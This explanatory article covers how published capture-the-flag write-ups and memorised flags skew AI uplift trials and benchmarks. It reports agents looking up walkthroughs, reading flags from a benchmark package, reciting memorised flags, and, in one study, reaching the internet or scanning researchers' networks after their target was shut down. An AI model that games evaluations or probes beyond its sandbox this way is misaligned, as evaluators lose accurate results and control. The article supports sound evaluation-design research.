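# Published write-ups and memorised solutions in AI-assisted capture-the-flag trials

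## Hacking challenges, published solutions and uplift trials

Capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions are computer security contests. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program, file or machine, and contestants score points by recovering and submitting it. Each of these puzzles is called a CTF challenge. The contests started among hackers at the DEF CON conference in the 1990s. Universities, companies and public agencies now run them too, mostly to teach.

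More recently, researchers have used the challenges to measure AI. Some give them to an AI system and count the flags it finds. Others give them to people, let half of those people use an AI system, and compare the two groups. Both methods have the same problem, because solutions to many challenges are on the web and a correct flag looks the same whether somebody worked it out or copied it.

### From task text to flag

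In an invented challenge called Night Ferry, the task text reads, "Passengers may only see their own tickets. The captain has one too. Site: ferry:8080." The solver opens the site, registers as a passenger and buys a ticket, which appears at an address ending in `ticket?id=1042`. The number looks like a simple counter, so the solver changes it to 1041 and sees a stranger's ticket. The site evidently never checks who is asking. Changing the number to 1 brings up the captain's ticket, which has `flag{nobody_checked_my_boarding_pass}` in its remarks box. The solver pastes this string into the scoring page, and a program marks the challenge as solved because the string matches the stored answer.

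The whole solution is to set the id to 1. Someone who reads this beforehand can capture the flag in a minute without being able to name the flaw or find it on any other site.

Real challenges usually take more steps. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes one from the Hong Kong competition HKCert, in which a login page asks for a password and then a series of one-time codes. The solver gets some of the site's source code. One file reveals the username and password, and another compares the codes so loosely that it accepts a true/false value in place of a code. The solver has to spot both mistakes and build a request that exploits both. The challenges in *Cybench* vary widely in difficulty. The first human team to solve the easiest took two minutes, while the first to solve the hardest took almost 25 hours.

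Organisers sort challenges into several categories. Night Ferry is a web challenge, in which the solver exploits a flaw in how a site handles requests. In cryptography, the solver recovers a message encrypted with a weak or misused cipher. Reverse engineering means analysing a compiled program, without its source code, to learn what it does. In binary exploitation, which contestants call "pwn", the solver takes control of a running program by giving it input that corrupts its memory. In forensics, the solver looks for a flag hidden in damaged files, memory dumps or recordings of network traffic. Challenges that fit nowhere else go under "miscellaneous".

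In a "jeopardy" contest, named after the television quiz, players pick separate challenges from a menu. In the main alternative, attack-defence, each team guards its own machines while attacking everyone else's. AI researchers mostly use jeopardy challenges because each one stands alone and can be marked with a string comparison.

It is very hard to get a flag by luck. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes flags as usually random strings, and even though many real flags are readable phrases, guessing almost never works. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed CAISSI), searched its records in 2025 and found that AI systems had often tried to guess flags but had never succeeded. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) attributes one flag to a lucky guess in 1,435 attempts by AI systems. A correct flag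 is therefore good evidence that the solver obtained it rather than guessed it, but poor evidence of where it came from.

### Why the solutions are public

A write-up is a published account of how someone solved a challenge, often with the code and the flag. Competitors post them after an event. Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues (2020) write in *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* that people do this to show that they solved the task and to share what they know. Students learn from write-ups, and organisers get ideas from them. By October 2020 CTFtime, the main community site for these contests, listed 12,952 challenges and 23,517 write-ups, an average of nearly two per challenge. This excludes write-ups posted on GitHub, YouTube or personal blogs but not listed on CTFtime.

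Organisers also publish solutions. The security company Snyk posted official write-ups after its 2026 contest, and its *Fetch the Flag CTF 2026* page links to competitors' write-ups too. Practice platforms keep old challenges open to anyone, and walkthroughs for those accumulate as well. Publishing a good write-up after a contest ends is legitimate and helps the community. It is a problem only for people who want to reuse the challenge as a test.

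AI researchers have then added a layer of their own. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic marking scheme, which lets different teams compare AI systems on equal terms. Three CTF benchmarks come up again and again:

- InterCode-CTF, from Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, has 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places at high-school level.
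- NYU CTF Bench, from Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, has 200 challenges from the CSAW student and professional contests that New York University ran between 2017 and 2023.
- Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges from four contests held between 2022 and 2024: Hack The Box, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert.

NYU CTF Bench, InterCode-CTF and Cybench are all public, including their answers. Each challenge in NYU CTF Bench comes with a file containing its name, description and real flag. The testing software withholds the flag from the AI system, but the file is in a public repository. InterCode-CTF also stores every task together with its flag. Cybench adds a solution script for each task, so that its maintainers can check automatically that the task still works. The four contests that Cybench draws on had already released solutions. In a summary of the benchmark,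 Zhang and colleagues thank the organisers of all four for releasing their challenges "along with detailed writeups".

There is a decent argument for this openness, which is that a public benchmark lets outsiders repeat a measurement. OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute had built CTF tests before Cybench but kept them private, and Zhang and colleagues object that nobody else can readily run those. However, publishing a benchmark also puts its solutions on the internet.

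### Trials with people, and runs without them

An uplift trial measures what AI access adds to people's results. The researchers recruit participants and let chance decide who may use an AI system (the AI arm) and who must do without one (the control arm). Everybody gets the same challenges and the same time limit. An arm's solve rate is the share of its attempts that end in a correct flag, and

uplift = solve rate in the AI arm − solve rate in the control arm.

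Suppose each arm has 40 people and each person attempts ten challenges. If the AI arm submits 180 correct flags out of a possible 400 and the control arm 120, the solve rates are 45% and 30%, and the uplift is 15 percentage points.

Participants are assigned to arms at random because groups that people chose for themselves would differ. Keener or more skilled participants might choose the AI, and the effect of their skill would then be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Under a time limit, a solution that takes a minute to copy helps most on challenges that would otherwise take hours to solve.

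(The word "uplift" has other uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials of this kind, notes that OpenAI has applied it to the change in performance from one model version to the next. That involves no human participants at all.)

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a trial that shows the design, although its task was a penetration test rather than a set of CTF challenges. In a penetration test, the tester has permission to break into a network and reports every weakness they find. The researchers sorted 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience. They randomly assigned one person in each pair to have access to an AI coding tool, while the other could use no language model at all. Each participant had eight hours, an identical attack machine and an identical copy of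 the target network.

Yu and colleagues then let the same AI tool attack the same network without a human operator. This exercise resembles a benchmark run, in which an AI agent (a language model that can issue commands, read the output and decide what to do next) works through tasks alone. A benchmark run has no human participants and no control arm, so it measures the agent's solve rate rather than uplift.

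How well an AI agent performs on its own can differ from how much AI access helps people. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the agent on its own never gained a foothold on any machine inside the network, while AI access helped more of the human participants to get findings there. The agent's result comes from only one autonomous run, so it is weak evidence by itself. Work at the research organisation RAND found the opposite pattern. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found little clear uplift in a trial with 157 people. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to AI agents, which solved each CTF challenge in under an hour with little guidance. The agents ran on newer models than the participants had used, so part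 of the difference is due to a year of progress in AI.

Anyone designing a trial has to keep this distinction in mind, because most measurements of leaked solutions come from agents working alone. Agents are easier to study in this way. Researchers can search the log of an agent's commands and their outputs, known as a trace, and can run the same agent with and without web search at little cost. A person who has attempted a challenge is no longer new to it on a second attempt, and no log records whether they half remember a solution from a blog post.

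For uplift trials, such measurements mostly show that the problem exists. If an agent finds a challenge's flag online, people and their AI assistants could also find it. A benchmark run doesn't show how often participants with a few hours and a chat window would do so.

### How a ready-made solution reaches a submission

Solutions can enter a trial through lookup during the trial, recall from the model's training, or leakage from the test environment or from earlier use of the tasks. Milner and colleagues classify the sources of an agent's flag in much the same way, as "looked-up", "recalled" and "leaked". The three routes call for different precautions. They may also favour different arms of the trial, so they can either raise or lower the measured uplift.

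**Lookup** means finding an existing solution while the trial is running. A participant can do it with a search engine, or an AI system with web access can do it for them, perhaps without their noticing. The system needs only a command line with an internet connection, not a dedicated search tool. CAISI found a run in which GPT-5, working on Cybench, downloaded a walkthrough, searched its text for "HTB" (the opening letters of a Hack The Box flag) and submitted the match. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes a more direct lookup, in which the researchers' agent installed the software package that accompanies NYU CTF Bench, used it to load the challenge and printed the flag.

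**Leakage** can happen without internet access. CAISI found that agents had seen the solution to a Cybench task in a configuration file accidentally left where they could read it. Challenges therefore need to be packaged carefully. The HKCert login challenge, for instance, gives solvers a copy of the site's files with a dummy flag and keeps the real flag only on the server under attack, so solvers can't simply read it from their copy.

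Solutions can also reach a trial through its participants, who may have played the original contest or know somebody who sat the same trial a week earlier. A participant's conversation about a challenge could end up in a later model's training data. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, says its training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 includes material that users have explicitly permitted for training.

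**Recall** means that a model reproduces a solution or flag it saw in training. Developers train models on very large amounts of public web text, which probably includes write-ups, and some researchers train models on write-ups deliberately. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, collected 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions and used each one to generate imitation hacking sessions. One language model played the contestant, and a second, which had the write-up and the flag, played the computer. They then trained other models on the sessions that ended in the right flag. Their best model's average score across the three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 33.4%.

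The new training data excluded every write-up from the competitions behind those benchmarks, so the gain can't have come from reading the answers there. The model seems to have learned technique from seeing many solved challenges, which made it better at others. Human students improve in the same way, and this isn't considered cheating. Recall is narrower, because it involves only the solution to the challenge being attempted. It is hard to tell from outside whether a model is using technique or recall.

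The usual first defence against recall is to check that a challenge's solution first appeared after the model's training data cutoff. If the stated cutoff is right, the training data can't contain that solution. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists both this date and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", an earlier or equal date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. The check needs the training data cutoff. For one model in the table, the training data cutoff is January 2026 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is August 2025, so a write-up from October 2025 may well be in the training data.

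Cutoffs also move with every new model, so a benchmark's challenges can come to predate them. When Zhang and colleagues assembled Cybench in 2024, nearly half of its tasks were newer than the cutoff of every model they tested except one. Its most recent tasks date from March 2024. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, which is later than every challenge in Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and InterCode-CTF.

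## Deciding what counts as a leak and how it shifts the measured uplift

Researchers have to decide what counts as a leak before they can keep leaks out of a trial. The decision depends on how specific the knowledge is to the challenge and on what they want the result to predict. Having seen something relevant beforehand isn't enough to count, because models and people both learn most of what they know about hacking from what other people have written.

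### Remembering a flag, a solution path or a technique

A model trained on text about the Night Ferry challenge might reproduce the flag itself, `flag{nobody_checked_my_boarding_pass}`, or only the solution path, which is to buy a ticket and change its id to 1. A model with no exposure to Night Ferry might still apply the general technique of trying somebody else's number where a site numbers its records. That technique works on many real sites, whereas the flag and the solution path are useful only on Night Ferry.

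Milner and colleagues describe a clear case of a remembered flag. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program and find the option that makes it print the flag. Every download failed, and the agent never ran the program. It then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag.

A remembered solution path is harder to spot, because the solver still has to carry it out. In the Cybench challenge Back to the Past, the web developers have left the site's `.git` folder, which holds its whole editing history, open to visitors. The solver downloads the folder, goes back to an old version of the site and reads a file containing the flag. A model that remembers this goes straight to the folder, but one that knows only the technique might also check for it early, as experienced web testers do, and would then capture the flag with the same commands.

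The contests exist to teach technique. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) note that the exact solution to one challenge rarely works on a later one, so technique is most of what a player can carry over. Lee and colleagues count relying on an earlier write-up as cheating, but treat searching the web for general methods as a normal part of play. On a challenge called "target_practice", their agent searched once for common exploitation techniques and read a tutorial site that contained nothing about the challenge program. It then found that the program would jump to any address a user typed in, and entered the address of a routine that prints the flag. The same agent without web search solved the challenge in the same way.

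This distinction is easier to draw than to put into an instruction. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told their agent, "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." They meant to rule out remembered write-ups and flags but not general security knowledge, though the sentence could be read literally as a ban on everything the model had learned.

Shortcuts that the solver discovers are not leaks. CAISI gave GPT-4o a task in which it had to send a specially built request that would trap a server in an endless loop. The model sent an endless stream of random data instead, which also knocked the server offline. This happened because the task was badly built, and it can happen even on a challenge that has never been shared.

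### Whether remembered solutions belong in the measurement

In 2024 a group of researchers reported that GPT-4 could sometimes exploit known vulnerabilities without human help. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 3*, mention a reply from the security researcher Chris Rohlf, who argued that the model may have applied exploits (code or input that takes advantage of a flaw) that were already public. This is a fair criticism of a claim about the model's ingenuity, but an attacker can still break into a system with a public exploit, so it's not obvious why a study of attacks should ignore them.

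Attackers don't need to discover a new flaw if the victim hasn't patched a known one, but they do need a working exploit and enough skill to adapt it. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on more skilled programmers to write such code, even for known flaws, and that an AI agent can now write and run it on demand. The victim is no better off if part of that ability comes from memorised material, so a trial that excluded everything the model had memorised would understate the danger.

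CAISI considers an agent's solution contaminated if it used information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what the realistic setting would offer. Someone attacking an unpatched server could find the published exploit on the web, so using it in a trial that models this setting may not count as contamination. Someone attacking a company's own custom software would find no solution online.

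The reply is that researchers often want to know how people would do against systems nobody has written about, and a solve rate that rests on remembered solutions is a poor guide to that. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that solved-or-not scores in general can't distinguish real capability from a good fit to the benchmark.

The reply is stronger for CTF challenges because most of them are invented. No shipping company runs Night Ferry, so remembering how to break into it doesn't help an attacker. Remembering its flag doesn't help either, since real targets don't have flags. The case for counting memory is good when the flaws are in real software, but it doesn't extend to invented puzzles. Researchers who want to credit remembered exploits can use benchmarks such as CVE-Bench, in which agents attack software with publicly catalogued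 vulnerabilities.

So the treatment of memory follows from the question:

- If researchers ask how much AI helps people attack systems with known, unpatched flaws, remembered exploits for those flaws count. The control arm should have the web, because an attacker without AI would have it. Wan and colleagues compared AI help with search engines for this reason, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes basic internet access as common in control groups there.
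- If researchers ask how much AI helps against targets with no published solution, a remembered flag or solution path is a leak. General technique still counts, since it would help on the new target as well.

OpenAI's highest cyber risk threshold concerns the model alone rather than people using it, but it is relevant to the question about new targets. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model can reach the "Critical" level by finding previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems and building working exploits for them, or by carrying out novel attack strategies against hardened targets. Reciting old write-ups does not show that a model can do either.

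### Calculating the shift

Suppose the researchers want to know about new targets, so they want the uplift on fresh challenges, whose solutions neither the participants nor the model could have seen. Some of the challenges they use are exposed, meaning that a solution has got out. Five quantities determine how far this moves the result:

- q0 and q1 are the solve rates on fresh challenges without and with AI.
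- c is the share of challenges that are exposed.
- s0 and s1 are the chances that somebody in the control arm and the AI arm, respectively, gets hold of the solution to an exposed challenge. Whoever gets hold of it solves the challenge.

The true uplift is q1 − q0. A leaked solution adds a solve only where the participant would otherwise have failed, which happens in a share 1 − q of attempts. Each arm's measured solve rate is therefore

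q + c × s × (1 − q),

and subtracting the control arm's rate from the AI arm's gives

measured uplift = (q1 − q0) + c[s1(1 − q1) − s0(1 − q0)].

The part in square brackets is the AI arm's gain from leaks per exposed challenge minus the control arm's, and it can be positive or negative.

If q0 = 0.20, q1 = 0.35 and c = 0.4, the true uplift is 15 percentage points and four in ten challenges are exposed.

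| Who gets hold of solutions | Control arm solves | AI arm solves | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| AI arm only, because the control arm is offline (s0 = 0, s1 = 0.5) | 20% | 48% | 28 points |
| Both arms equally (s0 = 0.5, s1 = 0.5) | 36% | 48% | 12 points |
| Control arm more often (s0 = 0.8, s1 = 0.5) | 45.6% | 48% | 2.4 points |

The AI arm performs identically in all three cases with leaks, but the measured uplift ranges from nearly double the true figure to almost nothing, depending only on what the control arm can find. If every control participant found every available solution (s0 = 1), the measured uplift would be minus 4 points, and the AI would seem to have made people worse.

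Equal leakage in both arms shrinks the measured uplift, because the control arm has more failed attempts that a leaked solution can turn into solves. In the earlier trial, with 40 people per arm and ten challenges each, each arm makes 400 attempts. If four of the ten challenges are exposed, 160 of those attempts are affected, and the participant gets the solution in half of them, or 80. In the control arm, 80% of those 80 attempts would have failed, so the leak adds 64 solves. In the AI arm, only 65% would have failed, so it adds 52. The AI arm's lead therefore falls from 60 solves to 48. If a share c of the challenges is exposed and both arms have the same chance s of getting the solution to an exposed challenge, the measured uplift is the true uplift multiplied by 1 − cs, which is 0.8 here.

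Equal leakage also makes an effect harder to detect. The number of attempts a trial needs grows with the variance of the two solve rates and falls with the square of the difference between them. If attempts are independent, distinguishing a 36% solve rate from a 48% one takes nearly twice as many attempts as distinguishing 20% from 35%.

The errors cancel only if s1 is about 1.23 times s0, which is the ratio of the arms' failure rates (0.80 to 0.65). s1 could happen to be that much higher because the AI arm has more ways to get a solution. The participant can find it, or the AI can look it up or recall it. If lookup by either of them succeeds 30% of the time and recall independently succeeds 30% of the time, at least one succeeds 51% of the time. But a control participant with a browser and no AI may spend more of the session searching, which would raise s0.

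Which uplift figure in the table is right depends on whether the reader is asking about known flaws or new targets. If the exposed challenges really did stand in for unpatched systems, and both arms could find published exploits as easily as real attackers can, the right figure for known flaws would be 12 points, because it would measure what AI adds for somebody who already has the web. For new targets, the right figure would be 15 points. The 28 points measured with an offline control arm would not be the right figure for either.

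### When people with AI solve almost everything

If q1, the AI arm's solve rate without leaks, rises to 0.95 and nothing else changes, with both arms getting half of the available solutions, the true uplift is 75 percentage points. Leaks raise the control arm's solve rate from 20% to 36% but the AI arm's only from 95% to 96%, so the measured uplift is 60 points.

Leaked solutions can add almost nothing to the AI arm's score. Even if the AI arm had every available solution and the control arm had none, the measured uplift would be only 2 points too high. Memorised solutions therefore barely matter in a trial like this one, although the usual worry is that they make AI look better than it is. Write-ups found by control participants can matter much more. If the control arm had all the solutions and the AI arm had none, the measured uplift would be 32 points too low, a loss of more than two-fifths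 of the true uplift. Once control participants find more than about 6% of the available solutions, the measured uplift is too low regardless of how many the AI arm has.

Values of q1 this high are plausible for some kinds of challenge. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, covers six cyber tasks that AISI expected to take human experts over eight hours each. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and that GPT-5.5 did the same once testers lifted a limit on how much text it could process. AISI has described its cyber tasks as private, so published write-ups are unlikely to explain these results. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network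 in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

Claims about public benchmarks are weaker evidence here because the solutions are public too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who called those benchmarks "totally saturated" and said that his company's agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks. The agents might well perform similarly on fresh challenges, but we can't infer that from their benchmark scores.

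The model doesn't reach the ceiling in every category. The testing company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra on 22 narrow challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% in network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% in evading detection. The model also solved 86 of 226 harder tasks involving current, real software and hardware. Leaks in the AI arm could still inflate the measured uplift a good deal on tasks like these, so it makes sense to do the calculation separately for each category.

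These figures are for agents alone, while q1 is the solve rate of people who have AI. At a live university contest with 17 new challenges, Tang and colleagues found that weak prompts and missing context held human players back more than the model's reasoning did. The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. Participants who can hand the whole challenge to an agent may get closer to the agent's own solve rate than participants with a chat window.

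Participants' skill also matters because it sets q0. Hack The Box let AI-assisted and human-only teams attempt the same 36 challenges in November 2025. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate across the whole field, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. One human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32. The teams weren't randomly assigned, so the ratios aren't uplift estimates, but they suggest that strong players have less room to improve with AI. If q0 is 0.85 and q1 is 0.95, equal leakage at the rates above turns a true uplift of 10 points into 8. The 15-point loss in the earlier example came from a control arm that mostly failed, as novices do, and safety researchers worry most about AI helping novices.

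On very hard challenges, both arms may fail almost every time. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, nearly all participants failed to complete the two harder attack sequences, with or without AI. When q0 and q1 are both close to zero, the shift is roughly c(s1 − s0), so equal leaks cancel, but a small difference in access between the arms could produce most of the measured uplift.

### Where the formula breaks down

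Having a solution doesn't always lead to a solve. A copied flag works immediately if the organisers haven't changed it, but a solution path may require tools that a beginner can't run. Therefore, s0 and s1 should stand for the chance, in each arm, of both getting a solution and using it successfully. That chance may differ between arms even when access is equal, because an AI assistant can help a participant follow a write-up they couldn't follow alone.

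People also tend to look for solutions when they're stuck, and skilled participants may be better at searching. The formula still holds if s0 and s1 refer only to attempts that would have failed without the solution. If someone later uses traces to correct a result, the share of all attempts in which a participant opened a write-up will often overstate the effect of leaks, because some of those participants would have solved the challenge anyway.

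A more serious difficulty is that exposed challenges may be easier or harder than fresh ones. Lee and colleagues found that agents did better on an old public benchmark than in live contests, but said they could not cleanly separate the effect of leaked solutions from that of difficulty. Suppose the exposed challenges in the worked example are easier. Without any leaks, the control arm would solve 35% of the exposed challenges and 10% of the fresh ones, while the AI arm would solve 57.5% and 20%. The overall rates are still 20% and 35%, but equal leakage at s = 0.5 now gives a measured uplift of 10.5 points instead of 12. The uplift on the fresh challenges alone is 10 points, so even the "true" uplift of 15 points depends on the mix of challenges the researchers care about.

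The formula also treats a solve as all or nothing. Aguirre and colleagues divided their attack sequences into questions, and novices gained most from AI on the early ones. A partial write-up might get somebody through those questions but not the later ones. Where participants earn partial credit, researchers need to apply the formula to each question and check whether the leaked material answers it.

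Leaks can also affect fresh challenges if one time limit covers the whole set. A participant who copies one flag in a minute has more time for the rest, and one who reads a good write-up may learn a technique that works on the next challenge. Both raise that arm's solve rate on fresh challenges, which the formula holds fixed.

Finally, control participants may get AI help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in a control group can use commercial AI tools after hours, and that search engines increasingly include AI-generated answers. This raises q0 rather than s0, so it would affect even a trial made up entirely of fresh challenges. If no solutions leaked in the worked example, but a quarter of the control arm secretly used the AI and did as well as the AI arm, the control solve rate would rise from 20% to 23.75%, and the measured uplift would fall from 15 points to 11.25.

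## Setting the rules for web search in each arm

The rules on web search largely determine how often participants in each arm obtain published solutions. They also affect q0 and q1, the solve rates without leaks, because people without AI depend on the web for manuals and tutorials. A ban on web search can therefore change the measured uplift even if it keeps out every write-up.

### What happens when agents can look solutions up

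Lee and colleagues tested lookup directly by adding a web search tool to an existing agent, D-CIPHER, and comparing the two versions on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. They used three language models and allowed up to three attempts per challenge. The agent solved 12.59% without search and 24.07% with it, which works out to 68 and 130 of the 540 model-challenge pairs.

The searching agent tried to use an existing solution 71 times, according to a count from its logs. It copied a flag in 63 of these attempts and worked from a write-up in the other eight. Subtracting 71 from the agent's 130 solves would probably overcorrect, because it might have solved some of those challenges anyway, and the 71 may include failures or several attempts at one challenge. Still, search added only 62 solves, so existing solutions could account for the whole gain.

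The agent's instructions for binary exploitation challenges required every plan to begin with a web search, and the sample plan suggested looking for "techniques and solutions". The experiment is therefore good evidence of what an agent can gain from published solutions when its instructions encourage it to look for them, but little evidence of how often people would copy a flag if they knew copying was against the rules.

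CAISI searched old logs of its Cybench runs and found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with a solution from the web and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025, acknowledges that the instructions had not forbidden looking up flags or walkthroughs.

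Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, put the share of Cybench logs solved this way at 0.3% or more. This average includes many runs by models that never solved a task this way, the number of attempts differed between models, and CAISI may have missed some cases. The figure therefore isn't a reliable rate for GPT-5, let alone for the far more capable agents of late 2026. Lookup was much rarer than in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, probably in part because their agent had a search tool and was told to use it. How often agents look up solutions seems to depend a lot on the setup researchers give them, and the same may be true of people.

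Neither study measured how much a write-up helps a solver who has it. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer while collecting training data for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They compared 8,361 write-ups from CTFtime with 658 challenges from an archive kept by the teaching platform pwn.college, and found at least one match for 150 challenges (23%). The share exposed was probably higher, since this count leaves out solutions posted elsewhere.

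They then ran six models on the challenges with and without help. Where a challenge had a matching write-up, they removed any flag from it and put the rest in the model's instructions. The average number of solves rose from 168 to 217. The weakest model had the largest relative gain, 64%, from 12.9% to 21.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a write-up, because more than three-quarters of the challenges had none. If the challenges with write-ups were as hard as the rest, the formula in the previous section gives the chance that a write-up without the flag turned a failure into a solve as about 0.2 for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 0.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

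The figures for people are hard to predict because the models were given the right write-up, whereas a participant has to find it, recognise the challenge and reproduce the steps before time runs out.

### What a search ban takes away

Lee and colleagues note that players usually begin a challenge by searching for the type of flaw, the relevant techniques and similar cases. In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet mostly to install software. On security challenges, they also read documentation and cheat sheets and consulted FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their factors.

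FactorDB helps with cryptography challenges because RSA, a common encryption method, is secure only while nobody can factor a certain large number. CAISI counts looking up factors there as legitimate. But for an old challenge, the factors may be in the database only because an earlier contestant added them, so it isn't always clear whether FactorDB is serving as a reference work or supplying a leaked solution.

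OpenAI's *Deep research system card* helps separate the value of published solutions from that of other web content. OpenAI ran deep research, a web-browsing agent it released in early 2025, on more than 100 public CTF challenges, then removed the runs in which the agent had found hints or solutions online. The table gives success rates for a single attempt.

| Level of challenge | With browsing, all runs | With browsing, contaminated runs removed |
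|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

Once OpenAI had removed those runs, the agent did about as well with browsing as without. The comparison isn't clean, since the removed runs weren't a random sample, but it suggests that manuals and tutorials on the web added little to what this model had already learned about such challenges. Browsing did improve the results on a set of unpublished virology questions.

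A novice without AI may not know how to start a debugger or what the flaw in front of them is called. Without the web, they can't look these things up, while a participant in the AI arm can still ask the model.

Suppose that when both arms can use the web but not write-ups, the control arm solves 20% of challenges and the AI arm solves 35%. If banning web search lowers the control arm's rate by 8 percentage points and the AI arm's by only 2, the rates become 12% and 33%, and the measured uplift rises from 15 points to 21 even though nobody has seen a solution. These losses are hypothetical, but the control arm seems likely to lose more whenever the model knows the manuals better than the participants do. The 21 points correctly measure what AI adds for people without internet access, but that isn't usually what readers want to know.

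### Open web in both arms

If both arms have access to the open web, the trial measures what AI adds for someone who can already search. This is also the most realistic setting. OpenAI reports that AISI left internet access on in its tests on simulated networks so that agents could find their own tools and work more like a real attacker.

Allowing open web search does little harm on fresh challenges, because they have no published solutions to find. On exposed challenges, both arms can find write-ups, though not necessarily equally often, since an AI system with web access can read many pages in the time a person needs to read one.

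To keep AI help out of the control arm, the researchers have to block AI websites and provide a search engine that doesn't show AI-generated answers.

Researchers who record screens and browsing histories can detect lookups under this policy fairly easily. They can look for a visit to a write-up shortly before a submission, or for a correct flag from someone who never connected to the target.

### No web in either arm

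Removing web access stops participants from looking up solutions, but the model keeps whatever it memorised in training. With exposed challenges, this combination nearly doubled the measured uplift in the earlier table.

AI developers have good reasons to turn off browsing when they test an agent on its own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a system card for a later agent, focuses on results without browsing "to prevent lookup-based solutions". Turning off browsing makes the agent's score more conservative. In an uplift trial, however, it also takes help away from the comparison group, which can make the uplift look larger.

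An offline test needs preparation. Before OpenAI tested deep research without browsing, it downloaded the necessary software packages and checked that every challenge was still solvable. In an uplift trial, the AI arm usually can't be completely offline, because most of the strongest models run on their developers' servers. The firewall has to let only this connection through.

Isolation can also fail. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during CTF-style tests that Irregular had meant to isolate. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which they shut down the target machine but the agent kept going, scanned their local network and began probing other systems. Network logs should show these forbidden connections, but they won't show a participant reading a write-up on a phone, so a trial with people also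 needs supervision in the room or a camera.

### Allow-lists and block-lists

An allow-list lets participants reach only the sites researchers have named. CAISI uses an allow-list for its cyber evaluations, in which agents may install packages and visit specific domains, while its coding evaluations are fully offline. A block-list leaves the web open except for named sites, such as CTFtime.

Both lists usually work by domain, and solutions often sit on the same domains as useful material. Lee and colleagues give nine examples of their agent fetching a solution. Two of the addresses are on CTFtime, and the other seven are on GitHub, either as files in code repositories or on personal blogs that GitHub hosts. A block-list that named only CTFtime would have missed the seven on GitHub. Blocking GitHub as well would have stopped all nine, but it would also have cut participants off from much security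 software and its documentation.

An allow-list that includes GitHub for its documentation has the same problem. Even letting an agent install packages can be too permissive, since the agent in this experiment got one flag by installing the benchmark's own package. A local copy of a fixed set of packages is safer than access to the public index.

Another problem with block-lists is that nobody knows every place where a solution has been posted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that an earlier method looked for leaks by matching addresses on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and so could miss forums, educational sites and question banks. In their own study of medical questions, which people copy widely between exam-preparation sites, the agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older benchmark.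 CTF write-ups spread in a similar way, through mirrors, translations and videos.

Search results can leak a solution even when the page itself is blocked, because search engines return short extracts that may contain the flag. Al-Kaswan and colleagues filtered the results before their agent saw them, removing references to the flag and to known write-ups. When they read through logs by hand, they found that the filter had removed everything directly related to the challenges. This is encouraging, but it comes from only ten challenges, and the best agent completed 35% of the steps on average, so few runs got far enough to need the last part of a solution. The researchers still list search as a possible source of leaks.

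Allow-lists and block-lists also affect the arms differently. Participants who know which manual they need can work well with an allow-list. Novices often need a search engine to find out what a technique is called, but in the AI arm they can get the name from the model. A narrow allow-list can therefore raise the measured uplift in much the same way as a full ban. A block-list changes the baseline less but lets more solutions through.

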